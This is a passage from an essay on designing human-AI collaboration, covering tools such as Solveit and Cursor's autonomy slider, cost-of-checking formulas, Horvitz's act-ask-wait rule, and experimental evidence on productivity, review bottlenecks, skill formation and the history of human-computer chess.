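Some preparations also don't centralise anything. Lazar and his colleagues wanted institutions that reduce present harms and can respond to new ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from the research institute RAND, which recommends spending money now to keep options open because nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go. Among other things, RAND recommends improving public understanding of AI and building tools that preserve human agency. Some work on human-AI interaction would therefore count as preparation for ASI. A tool that helps an engineer see what an agent changed and undo it is useful today, and would be more useful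 with a stronger agent, provided the engineer could still follow what the agent was doing.

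## How systems built around human-AI interaction work

Tools that help a person follow and correct a machine's work are an old idea. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to getting ready to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs, then saw the answer as soon as they were done. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that computers do this preparation while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. Licklider conceded that machines would eventually do most thinking better than people. But he expected a fairly long interim, which he said could last 10 years or 500, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together.

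Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, imagined an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect moves the whole structure five feet and looks at the result, and the clerk calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the person, tools, language and methods together as one system. Howard recommends the designer Bret Victor to anyone who wants to understand his own approach. Victor (2012), in *Inventing on Principle*, argues that people who make things need to see the effect of every change immediately. In his demonstration, he dragged a number in the code of a program that draws a tree, and the branches grew as he watched. When he dragged another number back and forth, the blossom shimmered as if in a wind, which gave him an idea for an animation.

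### The basic loop and the cost of checking

A person working with an LLM usually states what they want, inspects what the model proposes, and corrects it. They also learn about the problem, or about what the model tends to get wrong, and so make a better request next time. Karpathy calls the central part of this process the generation-verification loop. In *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Shawn Wang (2025) summarises Karpathy's advice from a June 2025 talk, which was to make checking quick and easy and to keep the AI on a tight leash.

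Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Checking the model's attempt takes 15 minutes, and if the attempt has failed, the person does the task by hand after all. If the model fails with probability f, the expected time is 15 + 60f minutes, which is less than 60 as long as f is below 75 percent. If checking takes 45 minutes, the limit falls to 25 percent. In general, delegation saves time if

f < 1 − c/T,

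where c is the time to check and T is the time by hand. A model that fails half the time would waste the person's time at 45 minutes per check and save it at 15. A better display can therefore make a model worth using even if the model itself doesn't improve.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless. If the person can repair it in 20 minutes instead of starting again, delegation saves time at failure rates up to 75 percent, even when checking takes 45 minutes. This is a good reason to give people output they can edit. The formula also assumes that checking catches every failure, which is optimistic.

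Checking in stages can save time too. Suppose the same task consists of four 15-minute steps, and the model is equally likely to get each one wrong. If the person checks only at the end, they spend 15 minutes checking and must redo the whole task by hand if any step is wrong. If they check after each step, they redo only the steps the model got wrong.

| Chance that a step fails | One check at the end | Four checks of 3.75 minutes | Four checks of 8 minutes |
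|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 minutes | 27 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 2% | 20 minutes | 16 minutes | 33 minutes |

Small steps save time with the weaker model, even if the interruptions double the time spent checking. With the better model, they save four minutes at most and can easily take more time than they save. Someone who prefers small steps with a very reliable model needs another reason, such as wanting to understand the result.

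Victor makes a program easier to check by showing the data it is working on. In his 2012 talk he writes a search through a list of six items, numbered 0 to 5. As soon as he types the formula for the middle of the list, the screen shows its value, 2.5. No item has that number, so he fixes the mistake within seconds. Most programmers would have to calculate the value in their heads or find the bug later with a test.

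Victor (2012), in *Learnable Programming*, adds that people need to see the steps that produce a picture, not just an instantly updated result. He compares showing only the result to a cooking show that cuts from a counter full of ingredients straight to a finished soufflé. The same complaint applies to an agent that returns only a finished program and a summary.

### Small steps and editable replies

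Howard's product Solveit puts the person and the AI inside the same Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The interpreter keeps data in memory between steps, so both can examine the same objects, run a line and see what it does. Each can also write tools for the other to use. Suppose a user has a file of daily rainfall and wants to know which month has the highest daily average. The work might go as follows:

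1. The user loads the file and looks at a few rows. Some readings are −999, the weather station's code for missing data.
2. The user asks the model for code to remove the missing readings. The model's code also removes zeros, which would delete every dry day and make the averages too high.
3. The user edits the reply so that it removes only −999, then runs it on five rows to make sure.
4. The user asks for the monthly averages and checks one of them by hand.

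If the user corrects the reply itself, the model continues from the corrected version. Objecting in a new message leaves the faulty code in the conversation, where it can still influence later answers. The user also had to look at the data to notice the problem. Thomas describes Solveit, named after Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, as the opposite of an overly "helpful" chatbot.

In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard says he almost never needs a debugger, because he builds programs in small pieces and sees each one work before writing the next. He thinks AI works better in this environment too. Ordinary coding agents mostly read and write text files and type commands into a terminal, which he compares to how people worked 40 years ago. These are one expert's impressions of his own product, but the calculation above gives some reason to believe them in cases where the model is unreliable.

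His interviewer, Tim Scarfe, objected that a skilled user can work in much the same way with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example by asking it to check claims one at a time or to build a display beside the code. Howard agreed, but he blames the tool rather than the user for the fact that this isn't the natural way to work with it. Defaults matter here because a tired programmer with a deadline will probably do whatever the software makes easiest.

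Scarfe also raised a common criticism of notebooks, which mix code, results and notes as Solveit does. People run the pieces out of order, and then nobody can reproduce the result. Howard's answer is nbdev, a tool he wrote that keeps experiments, finished code, explanations and tests in one notebook and runs the tests automatically. This solves much of the problem, but only for people who write tests.

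### The autonomy slider

Solveit keeps people close to the work all the time, whereas Karpathy wants them to choose how close to be. He calls this control an "autonomy slider". gu-log's *Karpathy's Viral Speech Decoded* (2026) describes four positions in the code editor Cursor, from least to most autonomy:

- The editor suggests how to complete what the user is typing.
- Command-K changes a passage that the user has selected.
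- Command-L changes whole files.
- Command-I lets an agent change the entire project.

In Cursor, a programmer renaming one variable might select a few lines and use Command-K. To rename it in 80 files, they might use Command-I and then read a "diff", which marks every line the agent removed or added. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0* cites Cursor's diffs as an example of a display that makes human checking efficient. The programmer has to read only the lines that changed, which lowers c in the formula. When an agent changes thousands of lines, the diff still takes hours to read.

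Karpathy wanted partial autonomy because a system that works once in a demonstration is still far from a product that has to work every time. In 2014 he rode in a prototype self-driving car from what is now Waymo, and nobody had to intervene. He thought self-driving had arrived, but years of work remained. He therefore advised companies to build "Iron Man suits", which strengthen the wearer, before trying to build robots.

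The slider suits anyone unsure how fast AI will improve, because users can turn it up as models become more reliable, without the company having to redesign the product. But to choose a setting, users need some idea of how often the model fails at this kind of task, and a single good demonstration can easily mislead them, as one misled Karpathy.

### Displays that show more, and tools that teach new concepts

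In 2025 the software researcher Geoffrey Litt criticised the habit of designing AI as a "copilot" that people talk to. He drew on a 1992 talk by the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who compared two ways of helping a pilot avoid a collision. A virtual copilot could warn the pilot and say which way to turn, or a better cockpit could make the other aircraft so obvious that the pilot avoids it without being told. Litt's model for the second approach is the head-up display, which lets a pilot read information projected onto the glass in front of them while looking outside.

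Litt's everyday example of such a display is the spell-checker. It underlines a misspelled word in red and the writer decides what to do, without having to ask an assistant to look for mistakes and then discuss its findings. Litt has applied this to programming by having an AI build a custom debugger, which let him watch how a program behaved instead of asking the AI to fix it. He accepts that a copilot may be better for routine work and thinks displays are most valuable to experts in unusual situations.

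People who rely on a display may stop noticing what it leaves out. For example, someone who relies on a spell-checker's red lines may miss "form" where they meant "from". Displays also used to take a lot of work, because a programmer had to build each one, but agents have made them much easier to build. In a June 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy listed "explainers, visualizers" and single-use apps among the things people could now simply ask for. Someone who asks for a visualizer hands an agent the whole job of building it so that they can stay closely involved in some other job.

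Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen went further in 2017. (Nielsen is the writer who, six years earlier, had worked out a range for the probability of superintelligence.) They argued that a good interface can give people new concepts to think with, and distinguished this from outsourcing a problem to a machine. Their main example was a tool for designing fonts. A neural network represents each font as a point z, a list of numbers from which it can draw the letters. To find out what "bold" means to the network, they took the average point for bold fonts and subtracted the average for fonts that aren't bold. Adding some of this difference to any font makes it bolder:

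new z = z + a × (average bold z − average non-bold z),

where the user sets a with a slider. Other sliders can make the letters more slanted or narrower. A designer who plays with them sees what changes when a typeface becomes bolder, including changes that thickening every stroke would not produce, and can use that understanding later without the tool.

Victor (2013), in *Media for Thinking the Unthinkable*, argues more broadly that people understand a system through the ways they represent it, and that today's representations were designed for paper. This is an ambitious claim, and fonts are a fairly easy case for it because anyone can see whether a letter has become bolder. A slider that made a contract "fairer" would be much harder to build, since people would disagree about which contracts to average, and nobody could judge the result at a glance.

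### When a system should act, ask or wait

A system that offers help also has to determine when to offer it. Horvitz proposed a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* in 1999 and tested it in LookOut, a program that helped people arrange meetings from their email. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate the probability that someone reading a message would want to open their calendar. Depending on that probability, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user whether to do so, or wait.

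The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted),

where u is the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The same formula works for asking and waiting. The values below are invented.

| Option | Value if the user wants the service | Value if not |
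|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 1 |

Asking never gives the best outcome, because it always takes a moment of the user's time, but it never gives a very bad one either. Asking is the best choice when it has the highest expected value.

| Probability that the user wants the service | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Wait |
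| 60% | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.70 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.53 | Act |

With these values, the system should wait below 33 percent, ask between 33 and 86 percent, and act above that. If the user can dismiss an unwanted calendar with one click, the value of acting wrongly might rise from 0.2 to 0.7. The system should then act above 50 percent, taking more initiative because its action is easy to undo. If a wrong action would do far more harm than a missed one, as when an agent deletes files that have no backup, the threshold for acting is close to 100 percent.

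Horvitz also recommended doing less when the system is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user take over. Similarly, a coding agent that is unsure what is causing a bug could mark the most likely function without rewriting it.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. A system that estimates 95 percent when the true figure is 60 percent will act and get an average value of 0.68, instead of the 0.86 it would have got by asking. LookOut had to answer only one question about each message, and it could learn from what its user did next. An agent working on a whole project faces hundreds of choices that its designers never listed, so somebody has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the agent has to recognise which kind it is about to make.

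### Companies founded on collaboration

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and announced that it would build AI that collaborates with people, rather than focus only on fully autonomous systems. Its first product, Tinker, released that October, lets researchers and companies train open models further on their own data while Thinking Machines manages the computers. Tinker gives customers more control over how a model behaves, but it isn't a new way for a person and a model to work on a task together. In January 2026, Humans&, a company co-founded by former researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google, also said it would build AI around people and how they work together.

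Solveit is closer to the loop that Licklider and Engelbart described, although its maker, Answer.AI, is a far smaller company. Companies with no stated objection to autonomy have done much of the practical design work. Karpathy's examples of the slider were Cursor, Tesla's driver assistance and Perplexity, a search company that offers anything from a quick search to a long research report. These companies have a commercial reason to offer every position on the slider, because customers want different amounts of help.

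### Handing over the whole task

The alternative is to write a prompt, let an agent do everything and look at the result. Howard finds this "inhumane" when the user never opens the files. He compares it to a slot machine, because you adjust the prompt, pull the lever and win just often enough to keep playing. He says almost everyone he knows who became very enthusiastic about AI coding changed their mind once they counted how much of what they had built was still in use. That evidence is anecdotal, and agents have improved quickly. Willison quotes Karpathy as writing in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Four months earlier, Karpathy had found them of little use on his own project.

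Delegation is most attractive when software can check the work. In March, Willison described how Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used an agent to speed up Liquid, a program for building web pages. Lütke gave the agent a file of instructions and a script that ran the tests and measured the speed. The agent then generated possible improvements and tried them one at a time. Shopify had maintained Liquid for 20 years, and hundreds of people had already worked on the code. Yet after two days and about 120 automated experiments, Liquid ran 53 percent faster on its benchmarks and made 61 percent fewer memory allocations.

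The formula for checking explains why this worked. Liquid has 974 unit tests, each checking a small part of the program. If an attempt takes only half a minute of a person's time, delegating a one-hour task is worthwhile as long as the agent fails on less than 99 percent of attempts. Lütke would have benefited even if most of the agent's ideas had been useless. The method would have been pointless if he had to approve every step.

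The July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust suited agents for a similar reason. An existing program settles most questions about what its replacement should do, and software can run the two side by side and compare the results. The port is a weak counterexample to Howard's doubts, which concern original design, not translation. But it is strong evidence against always working in small steps, because a person who inspected every translated function of a large program would spend months on checks that a computer could do overnight.

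Tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. IPyKernel, the notebook software that Howard later repaired with AI, was passing all its own tests while it was crashing in his product. Code that passes every test can also be hard to maintain. Karpathy still finds agents' code bloated, repetitive and brittle, and *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying "it works, but it's just really gross". The same article points out that nothing fundamental prevents labs from training models to write better code.

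How much this matters depends on what the code is for. Nobody needs to understand an app that one person will use once and throw away. Willison enjoys accepting an agent's code without reading it for prototypes and other low-stakes experiments. For software that other people depend on, he thinks a developer should understand the code well enough to explain it to somebody else.

The two ways of working also have more in common than Howard makes it sound. Scarfe suggested to him that nobody needs to know how a component works inside if its behaviour is clear and the tests are good. Howard said he quite liked that idea. He thought it makes software engineering more important, because somebody still has to decide what the components are, how they should behave and how they fit together. He concluded that IPyKernel was too big a piece to hand over. On this view, a team can delegate any piece it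 can specify and test, and the pieces can grow as models and tests improve.

Licklider saw that systems built around human-AI interaction can go wrong as they grow. He distinguished symbiosis from "semi-automatic" systems, in which engineers aim for full automation, fall short, and leave people the tasks they could not automate. The people are then there "more to help than to be helped". A programmer who spends all day approving changes they no longer follow is in that position, even if the software has an excellent slider. Most evaluations of AI tools test whether an AI can complete a whole piece of work on its own. As a remedy, Howard would have developers test whether the person ends up understanding the subject deeply enough to build the next thing easily.

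## What experiments show about people working with AI

Researchers have already run some of the tests that Howard asks for. Since 2020 they have compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. They have also timed programmers with and without AI tools, and taken the AI away to see what people had learned. Most of these experiments used models that are now old, and only a few changed the design of the tool while keeping the model the same.

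### Whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included an experiment only if it measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, they converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly

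g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores.

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average member of the better group outscores about 74 percent of the other group.

That was the average advantage of people with AI over people alone. But the combination scored 0.23 below people or AI alone, whichever did better. On average, then, the experimenters would have got better results by finding out which was stronger and using only that one.

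The average combines gains and losses. When the person was better than the AI, the two together beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. They describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The last column of the table below is a calculation of how often at least one of the two would be right if their errors were independent.

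| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People got most of the possible gain with the birds, but with the reviews they overruled the AI with such poor judgment that they would have done better to accept all its suggestions.

The kind of task mattered too. In decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it scored 0.19 above. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks is not, since its 95 percent confidence interval, from −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero.

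Many researchers had tried showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its suggestion, but neither made a detectable difference. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve collaboration through better displays. However, the analysis left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where one might expect collaboration to help most.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the data. The new set of studies hardly overlaps with the old one.

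| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 74 papers | 420 papers |
| Compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the line above | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The pattern held after the technology changed. The shortfall looks larger than before, but the intervals overlap so much that it may not have grown. The figure of −0.35 is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself.

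This time, design did seem to matter. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tried. Gains over the person alone were also larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. They also counted only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to come out, so their analysis is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

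Medicine provides a well-known example of the shortfall. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 on top of their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, each had an hour for up to six written cases, and those with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case against 565 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports median scores of 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, with an adjusted difference somewhere between −4 and 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

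The physicians had access to a model that outperformed them and gained almost nothing from it. They may have written poor prompts, or stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions, but Goh and colleagues didn't test either explanation. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 did score higher on open-ended questions about managing a patient's case, so the first result doesn't extend to everything physicians do. Both trials used written cases and a model that is now several generations old.

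### Whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers

Early experiments on programming used small, isolated tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as you type, finished about 56 percent faster.

METR ran an experiment closer to real work, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When they could use AI, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

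For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes, and afterwards they believed it had cut it to 80. With AI, it actually took them 119. Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists predicted a 39 percent saving and machine-learning experts 38 percent, according to METR's summary, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent, so its size is uncertain, but the developers were clearly wrong to think AI had saved them time.

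METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

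If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 4 percent of the time on the tasks developers submit, which make up four-fifths of their normal work, and 90 percent on the fifth they hold back. The true saving is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 90, or about 21 percent, but the trial would measure only 4 percent. METR thinks its figures probably understate the speed-up, and from talking to the developers it believes they gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19 percent slowdown is therefore a finding about early 2025, and it is a mistake to cite it as a fact about today's tools.

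Company records avoid this problem but have others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

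Not all of that came from AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI tools with the change among coworkers over the same months, and their main estimate is a 46 percent increase. A stricter method, which compares them only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, gives an increase of about 14 percent that could be due to chance. They think this method underestimates AI's effect when gains build up over time. Output did keep rising, from about 1.5 times the old level after three months of use to twice that level after nine, although busy developers may simply use AI more.

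The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output rose 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the latter increase was not statistically significant. That fits METR's first trial, in which people worked on mature projects they already knew well. The company had set no limit on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as close to the best an organisation could have expected.

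### Why more code has not meant much more software

The extra code at that company still needed checking. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests as before got no human review. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The tendency is similar in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

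The share of code changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that these measures of quality miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, which are the problems Howard worries about.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of software development using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The percentages below are the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

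| What they counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Lines of code increased 17-fold. Demirer and colleagues explain the fall-off by bottlenecks, because someone still has to decide what to build, review it and prepare the release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up for very little of the other. With equal weights on code X and human effort H, both starting at 1, finished output would be

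Y = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3).

If AI multiplies X by 2.8 and people put in the same effort, Y rises by 24 percent. With an unlimited supply of code, it would rise by only 26 percent. The equal weights are for illustration, and the estimate of 0.25 comes from the fall-off, which could have other causes. For instance, much of the additional code may not have been worth releasing.

Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in four app marketplaces from mid-2025, with a large increase in Apple's store and almost none on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The figures exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI may be helping more.

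Howard said in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* that there was only a "tiny uptick" in what people were shipping. He drew on a smaller study published by Answer.AI, *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026). Gallagher and Dimmendaal counted software packages on PyPI, the main public collection for Python, and saw no clear jump in new packages after ChatGPT came out. Newer popular packages got more updates in their first year than older ones had, but that trend began in 2019. Only popular packages about AI stood out, with 21 to 26 releases in their first year, compared with about 10 for other popular packages. The people who write the AI packages may be better at using AI, or investors may be paying them to work more.

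In April, Gallagher and Dimmendaal added a note that developers had created over 25,000 new packages in March 2026, nearly double the figure for March 2025. Howard's remark was accurate for the data he had, but the data ended just as coding agents became much more capable. He was also answering people who claimed to produce 50 times as much good software, and a near doubling of all new packages, good and bad, is far less than that.

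### Whether people keep their skills

Programmers may learn less from a task when they use AI to finish it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the library's concepts.

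Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports average scores of 50 percent for the group with AI and 67 percent for the group without. The AI group therefore scored 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter less, though news reports often describe the difference as 17 percent. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some of its members spent more than 30 percent of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

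Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Handed over everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
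| Began by asking questions and ended by handing over the work | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix their bugs | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over to it. The group with the best score let the AI write the code, so typing it by hand may matter less than Howard suspects. But the groups averaged only about four people, and participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later.

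The evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite competitions. The elite users may have used AI to practise more instead of skipping practice, or they may have been people who improve under any conditions.

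Those people were still learning, but Howard also expects people to lose skills they already have. The best evidence for this comes from doctors. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel. After months of working with AI, they found fewer growths without it than they had before.

### Experiments that change the design and keep the model

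If the design of the interaction matters, changing it should change the results even when the model stays the same. The software studies can't show this, because the models improved while agents were replacing autocomplete, and either change could explain a difference in results. He et al. couldn't isolate the effect of new models either. When they pretended that a model had come out in August 2025, the fake release seemed to help as much as the real ones.

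*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) came much closer to a direct test. By one summary, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 or without any AI, then took an exam by themselves. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat window, and another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers. Knowledge at Wharton reports the results in *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

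| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Changing the design removed nearly all the harm, but the students still learned no more than they would have from a textbook and notes, despite scoring far better in practice. GPT Tutor also contained material from teachers, so part of the gain in practice may have come from better information rather than from the different kind of help.

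Maier and colleagues used the same assistant throughout their experiment, in which 704 people practised fractions online and then took a test without AI. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only to people who asked for it. Between exercises, some participants also saw feedback on how much help they had requested, what that meant for their learning, and whether they understood the method. Others earned more points for doing more themselves: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

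The points had no detectable effect. The feedback multiplied the odds of asking for a full answer by 0.47 and the odds of success on the test by 1.51. People who would otherwise have asked for the answer half the time would now ask 32 percent of the time, and people who would have got half the test questions right would now get 60 percent. This is a worthwhile gain from a few lines of text, but it comes from one short experiment on a simple skill, and nobody knows whether people would start to ignore the feedback after a month.

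*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many separate studies, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used ChatGPT-4. Most of the coursework may have been too easy to need the better model, and comparisons between separate studies are less reliable than an experiment. Still, together with the two experiments on design, this is decent evidence that how students use an AI affects what they learn more than which of those two models they have.

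There is much weaker evidence that better interaction design improves the quality and speed of the work itself. The advantage of dividing up tasks is a correlation, and none of these experiments includes Solveit. To test Howard's approach directly, researchers could randomly assign programmers to Solveit or an autonomous agent, both running the same model, then time their work, count the defects, and ask them a month later to extend the program without AI. For that last measure, about 30 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. The same chance of detecting a difference half that size would take about 115 per group.

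## Whether people stay useful to the work as AI improves

Forecasters can accept the experiments in which people and AI did better together and still object that the advantage won't last. People help by doing what the AI can't do well, and each new model leaves less of that to do. The usual precedent is chess, where people went from beating computers to helping them to having almost nothing to add within about 25 years.

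### What happened in chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, by 3½ to 2½. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had won 4–0 a month earlier without computers. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. His explanation is plausible, but six games are too few to prove it.

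In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which people and computers could enter in any combination. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, beating grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov later wrote that Hydra, a machine built specially for chess, was no match for a strong player with a laptop. He concluded that a weak player who used a computer well could beat both a strong computer alone and a stronger player who used one badly.

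This is decent evidence that people could improve on the programs of 2005. It is weaker evidence about how much the working method mattered, because it rests on a few games and the winners may have known the software better than the grandmasters did.

The evidence for the following decade is weaker. Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle tournament, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs alone won 42. If the two kinds of entrant had been equally strong and numerous, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 30 percent of the time.

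By then people had little room left to contribute. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, had won 28 games and drawn 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Rating lists now put the best programs roughly 700 points above the best people. On the Elo scale that chess uses, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect an average score of

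1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

which is less than 2 percent for a gap of 700. The gap is approximate because people and programs have separate lists.

Someone much weaker than a program could still help it by spotting its rare mistakes. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs, offers some evidence on whether people still help. Nearly all games in top events now end in draws, as you would expect if the people add almost nothing. But perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw anyway, which would hide a small human contribution. It is very likely that people now add almost nothing, though nobody can say precisely when that became true.

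People's judgment can become less useful as AI improves, even if it gets no worse. Suppose a person choosing between two moves picks the better one 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the person is right in 63 percent of their disagreements. That falls to 31 percent if the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and to 4 percent if it is right 99 percent of the time. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined fit this pattern. When the AI was better than the people, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone.

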